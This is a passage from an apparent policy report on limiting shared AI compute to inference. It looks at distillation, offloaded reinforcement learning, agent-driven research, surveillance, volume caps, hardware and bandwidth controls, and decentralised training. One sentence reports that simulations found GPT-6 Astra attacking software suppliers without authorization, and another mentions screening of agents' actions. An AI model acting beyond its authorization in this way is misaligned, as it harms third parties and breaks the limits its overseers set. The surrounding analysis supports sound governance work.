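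These are Anthropic's own findings, and it has an interest in them because it supports export controls and cites the campaigns as a reason to keep them. Lichtenberg (2026) places the accusation in a long-running debate about the line between fraud and standard industry practice. Anthropic claims that the laboratories' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but it doesn't measure how much their models improved. The claim is hard to assess for DeepSeek, whose 150,000 exchanges are a tiny amount of data for model training.

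Still, turning outputs like these into a better model doesn't take much compute. If the 16 million exchanges averaged 5,000 tokens, they totaled 80 billion tokens. By the 6*ND* formula, training a model with 100 billion weights on all of them would take about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, or less than two days on 750 H100s. The recipient would need to start from a decent model, which it could download.

Distillation is mainly a concern when the provider offers a closed model. A recipient that runs an open model on rented machines already has the weights, so it gains little by training another model to imitate it. API access gives the provider the most control, but it may also be the only form of sharing that exposes the provider's best model to distillation.

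An open model could still help a recipient train a better one if it used extra inference to improve the outputs first. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google DeepMind that learned the board game Go by playing itself. Its developers repeated two steps:

1. They combined the current model with a search through thousands of possible continuations, which made it play much better than the model alone.
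2. They trained the model to predict the moves that the search had chosen and who would win, so that it could play nearly as well without searching.

After three days of training, the program beat the version that had defeated the world champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. After 40 days, the model played at about the level of a human professional without any search.

In Go, the rules determine who has won, so the program always had a reliable signal to learn from. Mathematics and programming provide a nearly as reliable signal, but most other work doesn't. Ord thinks it's unclear whether the same cycle would improve language models very much. But a recipient could certainly do the first step on shared compute, by generating many solutions to problems with checkable answers and keeping the correct ones to train on at home.

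To prevent distillation, a provider could leave its best closed models off the permitted list or watch for suspicious patterns of use. Anthropic looks for huge numbers of repetitive prompts about a narrow range of skills, and it detected the MiniMax campaign while the campaign was running. But resellers of access replaced banned accounts with new ones, and one network ran over 20,000 accounts at once. Preventing distillation is easier when the provider deals with a known government or company, because it can hold that recipient responsible for all the traffic.

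Keeping outputs on the provider's premises would be stricter. Clinicians, for example, could read a model's notes on a screen while the files stayed on the provider's machines, where nobody could copy them in bulk. That wouldn't work for a software company, which needs to take its code away. If the provider instead just keeps copies, the recipient can use the outputs freely and the provider can check them later. But a foreign company would then hold the clinic's notes, and many recipients want their own machines to avoid that.

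### Outsourcing most of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a bigger problem for an inference-only rule because much of the work is inference. The weights stay fixed while the model attempts tasks and a program or another model scores the attempts. The weights change only after the scoring.

Generating the attempts is also often the stage that takes the most time. *RollPacker* (2025) reports that, in one task where a model graded the answers, generating attempts took 71% of the time, scoring them took 7%, and changing the weights took 22%. Generation takes a larger share when answers are longer. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that it can take 70% of the computing resources when answers run to 16,000 tokens, and in *History Rhymes* (2025) it took over 95% of the time once the limit on answer length reached 32,000 tokens. Its share of the actual computation is lower, because chips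 that finish early sit idle for some of that time, waiting for the longest answer.

A recipient doing reinforcement learning could generate and score the model's attempts on shared compute and use its own chips only to update the weights. If updating the weights takes 22% of the work, its own chips could support about four and a half times as much reinforcement learning as before. If it takes 5%, they could support 20 times as much.

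Developers already use systems, described in *ReFlow* (2026), that generate attempts on one set of machines while training on another. The attempts come from a slightly older version of the model than the one being trained, and the training software tolerates the delay. Most of these systems are presumably in a single data centre, but distance isn't an obvious obstacle. A model with 32 billion weights takes up 64 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can carry in under a minute. By comparison, *SortedRL* puts a single round of generation for a model of that size at 15 to 20 minutes.

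However, reinforcement learning is only part of building a model. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), which accounts for the energy used to develop a family of language models, reports that reinforcement learning took about 1.4 million GPU-hours, or 17% of the total, excluding some data that the developers generated separately. A recipient building a model from scratch would still need its own compute for the rest. One that started from an open model could skip pre-training, and reinforcement learning might then be most of the project.

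The best protection against a recipient using inference access for reinforcement learning is a fixed list of permitted models. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the model changes with every update, so developers have to keep generating fresh attempts from the new version. A recipient that can't load each new version onto the shared machines can't run this cycle there. The agreement would have to name exact versions, or at least set a cut-off date, because a recipient could argue that "existing models" includes one it updated ten minutes earlier.

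A fixed list of permitted models restricts honest recipients too. A ministry that had fine-tuned a model for its own language on other machines couldn't run it without the provider's approval. The list also doesn't stop a recipient from using the permitted models to make training data.

Forbidding the export of weights would not be enough either. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) studies the attempts a model generates during training as a record of what it learned. Developers usually throw these attempts away. If the claim in the title holds widely, someone could carry the results of a training run out of a data centre as ordinary text.

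### Research by AI agents

A recipient could have many copies of a model do AI research instead of producing data. The leading laboratories now do this, and two of them published figures in September 2026.

Anthropic said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, according to *AI's role in building AI surging?* (Mint). *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Boston 25 News) defines "leads" as being able to complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (The Business Times) gives the same figures.

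As a measure of effort, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. The median researcher used over $600 of inference a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the top tenth used over $7,000. People still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a human 4 to 8 hours.

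Both companies measured themselves, by different methods, and outsiders cannot easily check the results. Anthropic worked from internal records such as Slack messages. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, examined Anthropic's earlier claims about automated research. It noted that surveys on this subject rarely produce well-calibrated answers, and thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially well before AI fully automated it.

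More agent work doesn't necessarily mean proportionally faster progress. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI's contribution to AI research would make progress keep accelerating without any growth in staff or compute. In their model, this happens if

*a* × *b* × *c* > 1.

Here *a* measures how much additional research improves algorithms in the long run, *b* is the percentage increase in effective research effort when AI capabilities rise by 1%, and *c* is the percentage increase in capabilities when algorithms become 1% more efficient. If any of the three is close to zero, the loop dies out.

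Using existing data, they estimate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration only if a one-point rise on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the actual figure since coding agents arrived at about 9%, based on what they call a rough back-of-the-envelope calculation. They don't think progress has reached the threshold yet, but they see the effect growing and don't rule out reaching it in the near future.

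That estimate is for laboratories with plenty of compute for experiments, which a recipient with inference-only access might not have. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs. They define experiments as training that didn't directly produce a public model, so an inference-only rule would forbid them. A recipient's agents could read papers, propose ideas and write code, but they would have to test most of their ideas on other machines.

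How much this limits the recipient depends on whether agents can make up for missing experiments. Suppose that research output is proportional to

*K*^0.3 × *E*^0.7,

where *K* is inference compute for agents and *E* is compute for experiments. Ten times as many agents would then double the output. If each idea needed a fixed amount of experimental compute, and the recipient had none to spare, more agents would add nothing. The exponents are only for illustration. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much the laboratories spend on inference for research.

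Agents can do some research without training a model, such as making inference software faster or finding better ways to prompt models, and they can test the results on the shared machines. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with this kind of work because checking it takes few resources. The work would mostly improve how models are run, but that would let the recipient do more with the same allotment.

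Agents also can't yet replace experienced researchers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but is much weaker at choosing goals. Inference-only access would therefore help a country that already has strong laboratories and spare chips more than one starting from nothing. China is in the first group, and most of the countries that development advocates have in mind are in the second.

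Monitors would have trouble telling AI research from ordinary programming, since both consist largely of writing and testing code. Anthropic says it screens every action its own agents try to take and blocks about one in 47,000, but it screens for dangerous behaviour, not for work on a forbidden subject. A cap on the volume of inference would be more useful, because a large research effort needs many agents working all the time.

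### Harm without training

A recipient that wants to cause harm may not need to do research or train a new model. Surveillance is the simplest example. Suppose a country's 20 million people each send and receive 1,000 tokens of messages a day, and its government has a model read all of them and flag a few. The 10,000-chip cluster from the previous section can read 20 million tokens per second, so it would get through a day's messages in 17 minutes. About 120 of the chips could do the job if they ran all day, which is a very small share of a national allotment.

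Cyberattacks need more capable models, and those models have improved quickly. AISI tests them on simulated networks, including "The Last Ones", which would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through. According to a paper by AISI, with a budget of 10 million tokens, the best model of August 2024 completed an average of 1.7 of the attack's 32 steps, and the best model of February 2026 completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no particular skill from the user.

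Models released since then can finish the whole attack. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer version of Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, an attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. An earlier version had failed the second simulation in AISI's tests.

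The simulated networks were small and had no active defences, and the models started with access to them. AISI says the results don't show how models would perform against well-defended systems. But they do show that a recipient could use one of these models to automate a good deal of an attack without changing the model's weights.

A recipient might also cause harm unintentionally. In September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without authorization more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A provider that lets a recipient run autonomous agents therefore has to consider how the model behaves as well as what the recipient wants.

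Restricting the recipient to weaker models would reduce the danger from cyberattacks, though the provider would have to revise the list of permitted models as open models improve. It would do little about surveillance, because even a mediocre model can sort messages. To prevent surveillance, the provider has to monitor use, which is fairly easy through an API. On rented machines, it would have to look at data that the recipient may have good reasons to keep private. A government is also unlikely to describe its surveillance as misuse, so the agreement would have to specify which uses are forbidden.

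### How much would a volume cap stop?

A volume cap is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to read the recipient's data. The simplest way to impose one is to supply fewer chips. The table compares several uses with the capacity of the 10,000-chip cluster, which could generate about 2 million tokens per second running a model with 100 billion weights.

| Use | Tokens | Time if it had the whole cluster's capacity |
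|---|---|---|
| One attempt at AISI's 20-hour network attack | At least 30 million | 15 seconds |
| A software project that would take an engineer weeks | Up to 1 billion | 8 minutes |
| Reading a day's messages from 20 million people | 20 billion | 17 minutes |
| 16 million distillation exchanges of 5,000 tokens each | 80 billion | 11 hours |
| Eight replies of 1,000 tokens for each of 20 million people | 160 billion | 22 hours |
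| 30,000 research agents for a day, at 67 tokens per second each | 170 billion | 24 hours |

The times compare amounts of computation. A single attack would take much longer than 15 seconds because the model works through it step by step. The distillation and research rows also assume a model of this size, but Anthropic hasn't published Claude's size.

A cap large enough to give everyone in the country eight replies a day would leave ample capacity for cyberattacks and surveillance. It would also allow a distillation campaign as large as the one Anthropic described, which would use half a day's capacity and could be spread over months. Of these uses, only the research agents would displace the public service, and a government that cared more about research could accept that.

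Caps work better for small allotments. Meeting Gitau's estimate of Africa's needs would take 285 GPUs. If these were H100s, they could support about 850 such agents, which is too few to rival a leading laboratory but enough to make over 150 attempts a day at the simulated attack.

A per-user limit would be tighter, since 30 million tokens equal 30,000 ordinary replies and few people need that many. A company could get around it by spreading the work over many accounts, as the resellers of Claude did. A government that issues the accounts could do this even more easily.

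Any cap also loosens over time. If the agreement caps chip-hours, better software gets more tokens out of each one. If it caps tokens, newer models do more with each token, so the provider would have to lower the cap or freeze the list of models to keep the limit equally strict.

### Can the provider still stop these uses?

The main counterargument is that the recipient's new abilities, unlike newly trained weights, last only as long as its access. If the provider shuts down the machines, the agents and the surveillance system stop working.

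Inference scaling strengthens this reply. Ord points out that when good results depend on a lot of inference, stolen weights are worth less, because the thief still has to pay for the compute. For the same reason, a recipient that relies on shared compute to get the most out of a modest model would lose much of that ability if it lost access to the compute.

The reply is weaker when the recipient has already obtained something of lasting value. At about four bytes per token, the text of 16 million long exchanges would fill 320 gigabytes, not much more than the 200-gigabyte weights file of the model in the earlier example. A description of a better training method might fill only a few pages. An attacker keeps stolen data after the attack ends, and a government keeps the names of the people it has identified. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign before the resulting model was released, but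 by Anthropic's count MiniMax already had over 13 million exchanges.

A partial shutdown may also achieve less than the provider expects. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the GPU capacity its researchers used for reinforcement learning on Astra fell by 59% in a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. A recipient that lost one permitted model but kept its chips would probably also shift them to other models, so the provider would have to withdraw the chips as well or make sure the remaining models were acceptable.

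## How can shared compute be confined to inference?

How firmly a provider can prevent training on shared compute depends on who runs the software and who holds the chips. If the provider runs the software, it can leave training out of the service. If it rents out machines, it has to rely on customer checks, contracts and measurements. If the recipient holds the chips, the limits have to be in the hardware or the building that houses it.

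### The provider runs the software

A recipient with API access can only run inference, unless the provider also sells fine-tuning, because the provider's software offers no other way to train. Most people who use AI models today already have this kind of access, so a provider needs no new technology.

An agreement for "API access" would be too vague, because some API requests can start a training job. *Redefining National Security Governance through Access and Compute* (Kim, 2026) gives "/train" and "/fine-tune" as examples of functions that a remote user might call. The agreement should list the functions the recipient may use.

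Managed platforms need more care if customers can upload their own models. The provider's software can load the uploaded weights and never write to them, which rules out training. But if the platform also accepts the customer's own programs, one of those could be a training program. Frequent uploads would also let a recipient run the generation stage of reinforcement learning on the platform and update the weights elsewhere. A limit of one new version a month would make that impractically slow, while still letting a ministry update its model occasionally.

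A recipient limited to inference can't adapt a model itself. The health ministry in the earlier example would have to include the relevant guidelines in every prompt and pay for the extra tokens. Alternatively, the provider could fine-tune the model for the ministry, keep the new weights on its own platform, and check the training text for anything that would remove the model's safeguards. But the ministry would have to show its data to a foreign company, and it couldn't take the adapted model elsewhere.

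A provider that runs the software can also screen what the model is used for. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe a classifier that reads every input and output and flags forbidden content, much like the filters AI companies already run. They expect it to cost less than a tenth as much as the inference it screens. A ban on a subject, such as cybersecurity, would be easier to enforce this way than a ban on a purpose, such as attacking networks, because to judge purpose the classifier would have to work out what the user intended.

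### Rented machines and their customers

On rented machines, the recipient installs its own software, so it can train models unless something stops it. Cloud companies can at least identify the recipient through know-your-customer checks.

Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, point out that a cloud company can keep checking who the user is throughout a rental, whereas an exporter can check only the first buyer. They advised the US government to require identity checks only for customers whose use of compute exceeded a high threshold, initially based on training runs of 10^26 operations. For smaller customers, the government would only collect totals for each region every six months. A sudden rise in small jobs from China, for example, might mean that developers were splitting up a large training run, or that they were moving routine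 work abroad to free their own chips for training.

Cloud companies already collect much of the information such checks require. Heim and colleagues list names, identity documents, bank details, tax numbers, login locations, time zones and the language set on the user's device, though customers can fake much of this. Cloud companies could copy banks' "enhanced due diligence" for the few customers that rent enough machines to train a frontier model. Banks sometimes commission intelligence reports on a client and its ultimate owner.

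These checks keep out excluded customers, but they don't confine an approved customer to inference. If the recipient is a foreign health ministry with a signed agreement, the provider already knows who it is but doesn't know what the ministry's machines are doing.

A provider could immediately add a contract term that forbids training. The term wouldn't stop the machines from being used for training, but it would give the provider clear grounds to act if it discovered a breach. Heim and colleagues suggest that large customers also declare what they intend to run, so that the provider can compare the declaration with its own measurements and ask about any mismatch.

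A breach of an inference-only contract is hard to discover. By default, cloud companies look at a customer's code or data only with permission, when they need to keep the machines working, or when the law compels them to. The contract could permit spot checks, but many recipients rent machines because they don't want a foreign company to read their data. Spot checks would remove much of the advantage they get from renting machines instead of using an API.

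### What a cloud company can already see

A cloud company can tell quite a lot about a job without reading its code or data. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers, large and small, between October 2023 and February 2024, and also studied privacy policies and public datasets. The table summarises their findings.

| Information | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
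|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, payment card, login location | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing records | Type and number of machines, hours of use | Yes | Hardly, if at all |
| Cluster measurements | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, probably with some loss of speed |
| Machine measurements | How busy the processors and memory are | Some do | Partly, probably with some loss of speed |
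| The job itself | Code, data, training settings | No | Providers don't normally look |

Billing records are the hardest to fake, and a provider can use them to calculate an upper limit on how much training a customer could have done. It multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the hours of use, and an assumed utilisation. A customer that rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days, at 40% of peak, gets at most about 10^24 FLOP. That is a sixth of what it takes to train the 100-billion-weight model from the earlier example, so the provider can rule out a run of that size without further inspection. It can't rule out fine-tuning or training a smaller model.

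Measurements from the machines can narrow the estimate. AI chips contain counters that record how many instructions they carry out, and providers can measure traffic to and from memory. Traffic between machines indicates which of them are working on the same job. Heim and colleagues think providers could use such data to tell large training runs from large-scale inference, but this leaves open how accurately they could do so, especially if the customer is trying to hide something.

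A customer can also spread a training run over several providers so that no single bill looks suspicious. It might use them all at once, or train with one for a while, save the weights, and continue with the next. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend that providers watch how fast a customer could compute as well as how much it has computed in total. A customer that rents 50,000 chips for a week may stay below a limit on total compute, but the provider could tell from the number of chips alone that the customer might be doing part of a much larger training run.

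Providers would still need to compare customer information, but competitors are reluctant to share their customer lists, and competition law may forbid it. Heim and Egan suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that would let two companies find out which near-threshold customers they have in common without learning anything about the others.

Most of these tools already exist because cloud companies need them to bill customers and keep their machines running. An honest recipient faces little more than paperwork and some loss of privacy. However, the tools only limit and reveal training on rented machines and don't block it.

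### A quota on cumulative compute

In a proposal published by the Korea Economic Institute in 2026, Kim, an export compliance specialist, calls for the United States and South Korea to jointly license compute by how much each user consumes over time. He argues that counting exported chips is inadequate because a government may license a shipment for one purpose and have no way to notice if a customer later uses far more compute than expected.

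His example is a set of 100 H100s. One organisation uses them for a two-day experiment, while another trains models on them almost every day for six months. An export regime that counts chips treats both uses alike. At 40% of peak speed, however, the experiment uses about 7 × 10^21 FLOP and the six months of training about 6 × 10^23, roughly 90 times as much.

Kim writes that the second organisation could rapidly build "strategic-level" capabilities for military and security use. That seems too strong for a cluster of this size. In six months it could provide about a tenth of the compute that the 100-billion-weight model needed, though that would be ample for fine-tuning an existing model for military purposes. The general point about time holds for larger clusters.

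Under the proposal, a licence would set a ceiling on the compute that a country, organisation or project may use in a given period. Allies would get higher ceilings and more flexible terms. Data centres would attach details such as nationality, employer and project to each account, and software would enforce the limits. For example, the software might allow a public research project in an allied country a certain number of GPU-hours a month, or bar accounts of certain nationalities from training functions on the most powerful clusters.

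The ban on training functions would work on a managed platform, where training is a separate service that the provider can switch off. It wouldn't work on a rented machine, because the customer writes its own training program and the provider has no function to block. There, the quota alone would have to prevent training.

Whether a quota could confine shared compute to inference depends on the unit it is set in. Suppose the 10,000-chip cluster serves a country of 20 million people, and that this service takes up to 7.2 million GPU-hours a month. Training the 100-billion-weight model takes about 4.2 million. If the quota is 7.2 million GPU-hours a month, the recipient can stop the service, train the model within the month, and have 3 million GPU-hours left.

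A quota in FLOP would be tighter, because chips that write text do far less arithmetic per hour than chips that train. At the 4% of peak speed assumed earlier, a month of writing replies takes about 10^24 FLOP, while the training run takes 6 × 10^24. The training run would therefore use up about six months of the quota, and the recipient would have to suspend the public service for that time, which its citizens would notice. Kim's definition of compute allows such a quota, because it includes the intensity of the work as well as chips and hours. But the provider would need reliable measurements from inside the machines, and a service that mainly reads long documents would need a higher quota, since reading uses the chips more fully.

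Kim acknowledges that an organisation's AI capability also depends on its data, engineers and model design. He thinks a quota is most informative where an organisation has long-term access to powerful chips and uses them for frontier training. He gives no figures for the ceilings. Neither the United States nor South Korea had such a quota when he wrote. BIS's rule of November 2026 counts a data centre's capacity for restricted companies, not the compute they use over time. Kim recommends that the two governments set up a working group and then try a quota in a few high-risk fields.

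A quota is less intrusive for the recipient than an inspection of its code. But it could cut off a public service that became more popular than planned, so the recipient would want a way to raise the quota at short notice.

### Slow links between groups of chips

When the recipient holds the chips, the provider cannot monitor their use through billing records or stop it by closing an account. It can still require the recipient to connect the chips in a way that suits inference but not large training runs.

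Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into "pods" of 128 chips. Chips within a pod would have normal fast links, at 400 gigabits per second or more. The link between a pod and everything outside it would carry only 1 megabit per second, slower than an ordinary home connection.

The limit works because of the difference in size between gradients and text. Scher and Thiergart base their calculation on Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta with 405 billion weights, which Meta trained mostly on pods of 128 H100s. In training, each pod has to send out a gradient for every weight at every step. At two bytes per gradient and one step every 6.2 seconds, that comes to

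810 gigabytes / 6.2 seconds = 131 gigabytes per second.

In inference, the pod only has to exchange tokens with the outside world. A pod can read about 40,000 tokens per second, and 17 bits are enough to identify any token in the model's vocabulary of 128,000. The link must therefore carry

40,000 × 17 bits = 85 kilobytes per second.

Training needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference. Developers can narrow this gap by exchanging gradients less often and compressing them. Scher and Thiergart assume that each method cuts the requirement 100-fold, so training would still need about 13 megabytes per second. They suggest a cap of 1 megabit per second (125 kilobytes per second), which is enough for the tokens but about 100 times too slow for the training run. They call these figures illustrative.

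A recipient might try to get around the cap by splitting the model instead of the data, with the early layers in one pod and the later layers in the next. The pods would exchange the intermediate results for each token instead of the gradients. These results are much smaller than the gradients but still much larger than the tokens. Scher and Thiergart consider a huge model built with unusually small intermediate results for this purpose. Under the cap, it would train on about 12.5 tokens per second. Even with 100-fold compression, training would be about 2,000 times slower than Meta's.

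They also mention a more direct approach for models split across chips by layer, where data can flow through the chips in only one direction. Inference mostly sends data forward through the layers, while training also has to send gradients back. The one-way restriction would probably need custom network equipment, and it's unclear how easily a recipient could get around it.

The cap has practical drawbacks even for honest users. At 1 megabit per second, loading the 405-billion-weight model into a pod would take 75 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore want a physical switch that turns on a fast link occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. Pods could also use that link to exchange gradients, but each would have taken about 28,000 training steps on its own between exchanges, and the experiments Scher and Thiergart cite went up to only 500. The cap would also rule out most images, audio and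 video, unless certain pods were exempt and monitored more closely.

Someone also has to make sure that the recipient doesn't add a cable. This would take cameras, random inspections and perhaps a metal enclosure around each pod to block radio signals. Inspectors wouldn't need to see the recipient's code, data or weights, which may make the scheme easier to accept than spot checks of its software.

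Small training jobs would escape the limit. A single pod of 128 H100s would need almost four years to train the 100-billion-weight model, but it could do the ministry's fine-tuning in about 20 minutes. This is much better than a complete ban on training for a recipient that only wants to adapt existing models, but it's a serious gap for a provider that worries about recipients removing safeguards.

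Reinforcement learning falls in between. If one pod updated the weights and the others generated attempts, each new 200-gigabyte version would take more than two weeks to reach the others over the slow link, or up to two days if they waited for the fast one. A single pod could still run the whole cycle. Scher and Thiergart warn that link limits may stop working if developers come to spend most of their training compute on generating data, which is inference.

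In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that such a system would take less than two years to develop, mostly from existing parts. No deal or rule now in force requires one. It would be easy to undo, since a recipient could expel the inspectors and reconnect its chips. Manufacturers could instead build chips that link at high speed only to a fixed set of other chips, but Scher and Thiergart estimated that this new hardware was three to five years away.

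### Chips that only run models

A provider could avoid policing cables by supplying chips that can't train at all. Several companies already make chips for inference, including Groq, Amazon (Inferentia) and the maker of the Sohu chip.

Most of these companies designed their chips to make inference fast, not to prevent training. Scher and Thiergart conclude that some current inference chips could probably be used for training without much effort, citing a blog post about training on Inferentia. Other chips may be too limited for training. Some run operations in a fixed order that suits inference and lack the operations needed for the backward pass.

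Even the more limited chips might not stop a determined government. It could run the missing operations on other chips, or find a training method that approximates them. Future training methods might also be designed for these chips. Scher and Thiergart think it may be "extremely difficult or effectively impossible" to make an inference chip that withstands such efforts. They think the chips are much more likely to work against companies, which have fewer resources and are more likely to obey the law.

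Whether inference chips are used for training depends heavily on the recipient's intentions and skills. A hospital network probably won't hire engineers to turn them into a training cluster. A state that wants a frontier model might, but it would lose much of the speed that makes a large cluster useful. Inference chips could therefore be worth supplying even if they make training expensive rather than impossible.

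The recipient also takes a risk, because a chip that can run only certain operations in a certain order may be useless for the next kind of model, and its owner can't switch it to other work. Scher and Thiergart estimated that a purpose-built design that is bad enough at training would take at least two years to develop, and more time to mass-produce.

### Licences that expire

A provider could make a chip stop working unless someone renews its licence, instead of restricting what the chip can compute. The chip's firmware (the built-in software that controls the hardware) would check for a valid licence and disable the chip if there were none.

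Each licence would contain the chip's identity, an expiry date or a maximum number of FLOP, and a digital signature that only the issuer can produce. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because the issuer can send new licences on a portable drive. The issuer can also attach conditions to renewal, such as a report on how the chip has been used or proof of its location.

An expiring licence restores the provider's power to withdraw access, which it otherwise loses when it sells a chip, but doesn't distinguish between training and inference. How much it helps against training depends on its length. With a 30-day licence, the owner of 10,000 chips could train the 100-billion-weight model in 17 days and keep the weights after the chips shut down. With a five-day licence, the owner would need three renewals to finish training, giving an inspector three chances to notice.

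Short licences are much worse for an honest recipient. If a licence arrives late or the issuer withholds it over a diplomatic dispute, a hospital's transcription service stops, even though the hospital owns the chips. A purchase on these terms is closer to a rental, and the recipient might reasonably expect to pay less. The issuer could reduce the risk of interruption by sending several licences in advance, but this would also give a dishonest recipient more time to train models.

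Scher and Thiergart think a firmware update may be able to add licences to existing chips, and that this would take one to three years. They think it is very unlikely to be secure against a government, whose engineers might alter the firmware or reinstall an older version that doesn't check for a licence. Some chips, including the H100, seem to have protection against reinstalling older firmware, but probably not enough. Cameras and tamper-evident seals could partly make up for this weakness if the recipient let inspectors into the building.

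### Programmable controls

The most flexible hardware-enabled mechanism is a small secure processor next to each AI chip, with both inside an enclosure that disables the chip if anyone opens it. The processor can observe or control what passes in and out of the chip, and the parties can update its rules later. Researchers call such designs flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. Justen's looser variant of inference-only access, which allows some training below a threshold, would need something similar.

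Scher and Thiergart describe several rules that such a processor could enforce:

- The chip runs only approved programs. An international authority might certify a particular program for running Llama 70B on a particular type of server and forbid everything else.
- The chip can train, but only in groups of up to 16. That would permit the ministry's fine-tuning and make a large run impractical.
- The chip exchanges data only with certain other chips, which would create pods without any need to inspect cables.
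- The chip refuses to carry out backward passes.

The last rule is probably the hardest to implement. The backward pass consists mostly of the same matrix multiplications as the forward pass, so the processor would have to distinguish multiplications used for training from those used for inference. Scher and Thiergart estimate that developing this capability would take two to 15 years, and may be impossible. It would probably require everyone to use approved software libraries instead of writing their own code for the chips.

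A list of approved programs avoids that problem but requires a lot of administration, because developers constantly update the software that runs models and each new version would need approval. The recipient would always be somewhat behind. It would also depend on the authority to approve models that suit the recipient's languages and needs as promptly as those that suit the provider.

Both sides also have to trust the processor. The provider has to believe that the recipient can't break into it, and the recipient has to believe that it contains no hidden way to spy on the recipient's data or shut down the chips. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected secure versions to take two to five years, though one that could be added to existing chips might take less than two years to design and test. The measures Nvidia and the US Congress have taken up so far are for tracking where chips are, which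 is much simpler than controlling what they compute.

### Training over ordinary internet connections

Limiting link speed can confine shared compute to inference only if training needs fast links. Decentralised training, which trains one model across separate sites over ordinary, slower networks, weakens that assumption.

The best-documented large example is Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe how separate participants trained it over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. A blockchain-based scheme rewarded them for the compute they contributed. Each participant had at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, and up to 20 participants contributed at any one time. They repeated three steps:

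1. Each participant trained its own copy of the model for 30 steps, which took about 20 minutes.
2. It worked out how its weights had changed and compressed the result more than 146-fold, by keeping only the 64 largest of every 4,096 numbers and rounding those heavily. It saved what it had left out and added it to the next round.
3. The participants exchanged these compressed changes, averaged them, and updated their copies so that all were identical again.

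The exchange took about 70 seconds, even though each participant was limited to 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. The chips therefore spent about 94.5% of their time training. An earlier project, INTELLECT-1, reached only about 82% with a much smaller model.

In tests, the model was roughly as good as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional data centre and released in 2023. Lidin and colleagues call theirs the largest decentralised training run so far. 0G Labs (2026) disputes this, saying it trained a model with 107 billion weights with China Mobile in July 2025, over connections of 1 gigabit per second. That claim comes from a company press release, and the number of weights alone doesn't show which run used more compute, since compute depends equally on the number of training tokens.

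Participants may not even need data-centre chips. *Agora* (2026) reports that 330 contributors, most of them with consumer GPUs, trained a model with 8.6 billion weights on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. Each held only one part of the model, so nobody needed enough memory for all of it. The training run used only about a twentieth as much compute as Covenant-72B, but it shows that small and unreliable machines can contribute to training.

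Given these results, a weak link limit that left each pod with an ordinary office connection would do little to prevent a run like Covenant-72B. A government that controlled all the sites would also have an easier task than the Covenant team, which had to score strangers' contributions to guard against errors and cheating.

The cap of 1 megabit per second is more robust. The Covenant run reduced communication by a factor of about 4,400 (146 × 30), less than the 10,000 that Scher and Thiergart had allowed for. At 1 megabit per second, the exchange would have taken at least two hours instead of 70 seconds, making each round about seven times as long. A pod of 128 chips would be slowed even more, because it would finish its share of the training sooner and then wait just as long for the exchange. But a recipient could train for more than 30 steps between exchanges, and compression methods may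 improve.

The provider could respond by tightening the cap, but not by much, because inference needs up to 85 of the 125 kilobytes per second the cap allows. Scher and Thiergart think compression could reduce a token from 17 bits to less than one, which would allow a cap more than ten times as strict.

Decentralised training also makes it riskier to ignore small data centres. If inspectors visit only the largest, a recipient could spread its training over many sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each. But spreading out the training doesn't reduce the total compute it needs. By the 6*ND* formula, Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of what Llama 3 70B needed. A model at the diffusion rule's marker of 10^26 would take about 200 times as much as Covenant-72B. Someone still has to supply the chips for that, so limits on sales, quotas and expiring licences remain effective as long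 as they cover all of a recipient's sites together.

Rented machines remain fairly easy to control, because the provider measures the data that leaves them. Each Covenant participant must have sent at least about a gigabyte in every round, whereas an eight-chip server that only wrote text would send well under 100 megabytes in the same time. Decentralised training makes no difference to API access, since the recipient has no chips or weights to train with.

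## Can training be told from inference by watching the machines?

Software can usually recognise training from measurements such as a chip's power draw, without reading any code or data. Researchers call this workload classification. A provider that rents out machines could use it to supplement billing records, and a recipient that owns its chips might prefer it to software inspections. But disguised training is harder to recognise, and some ordinary jobs look like training.

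### How a classifier works

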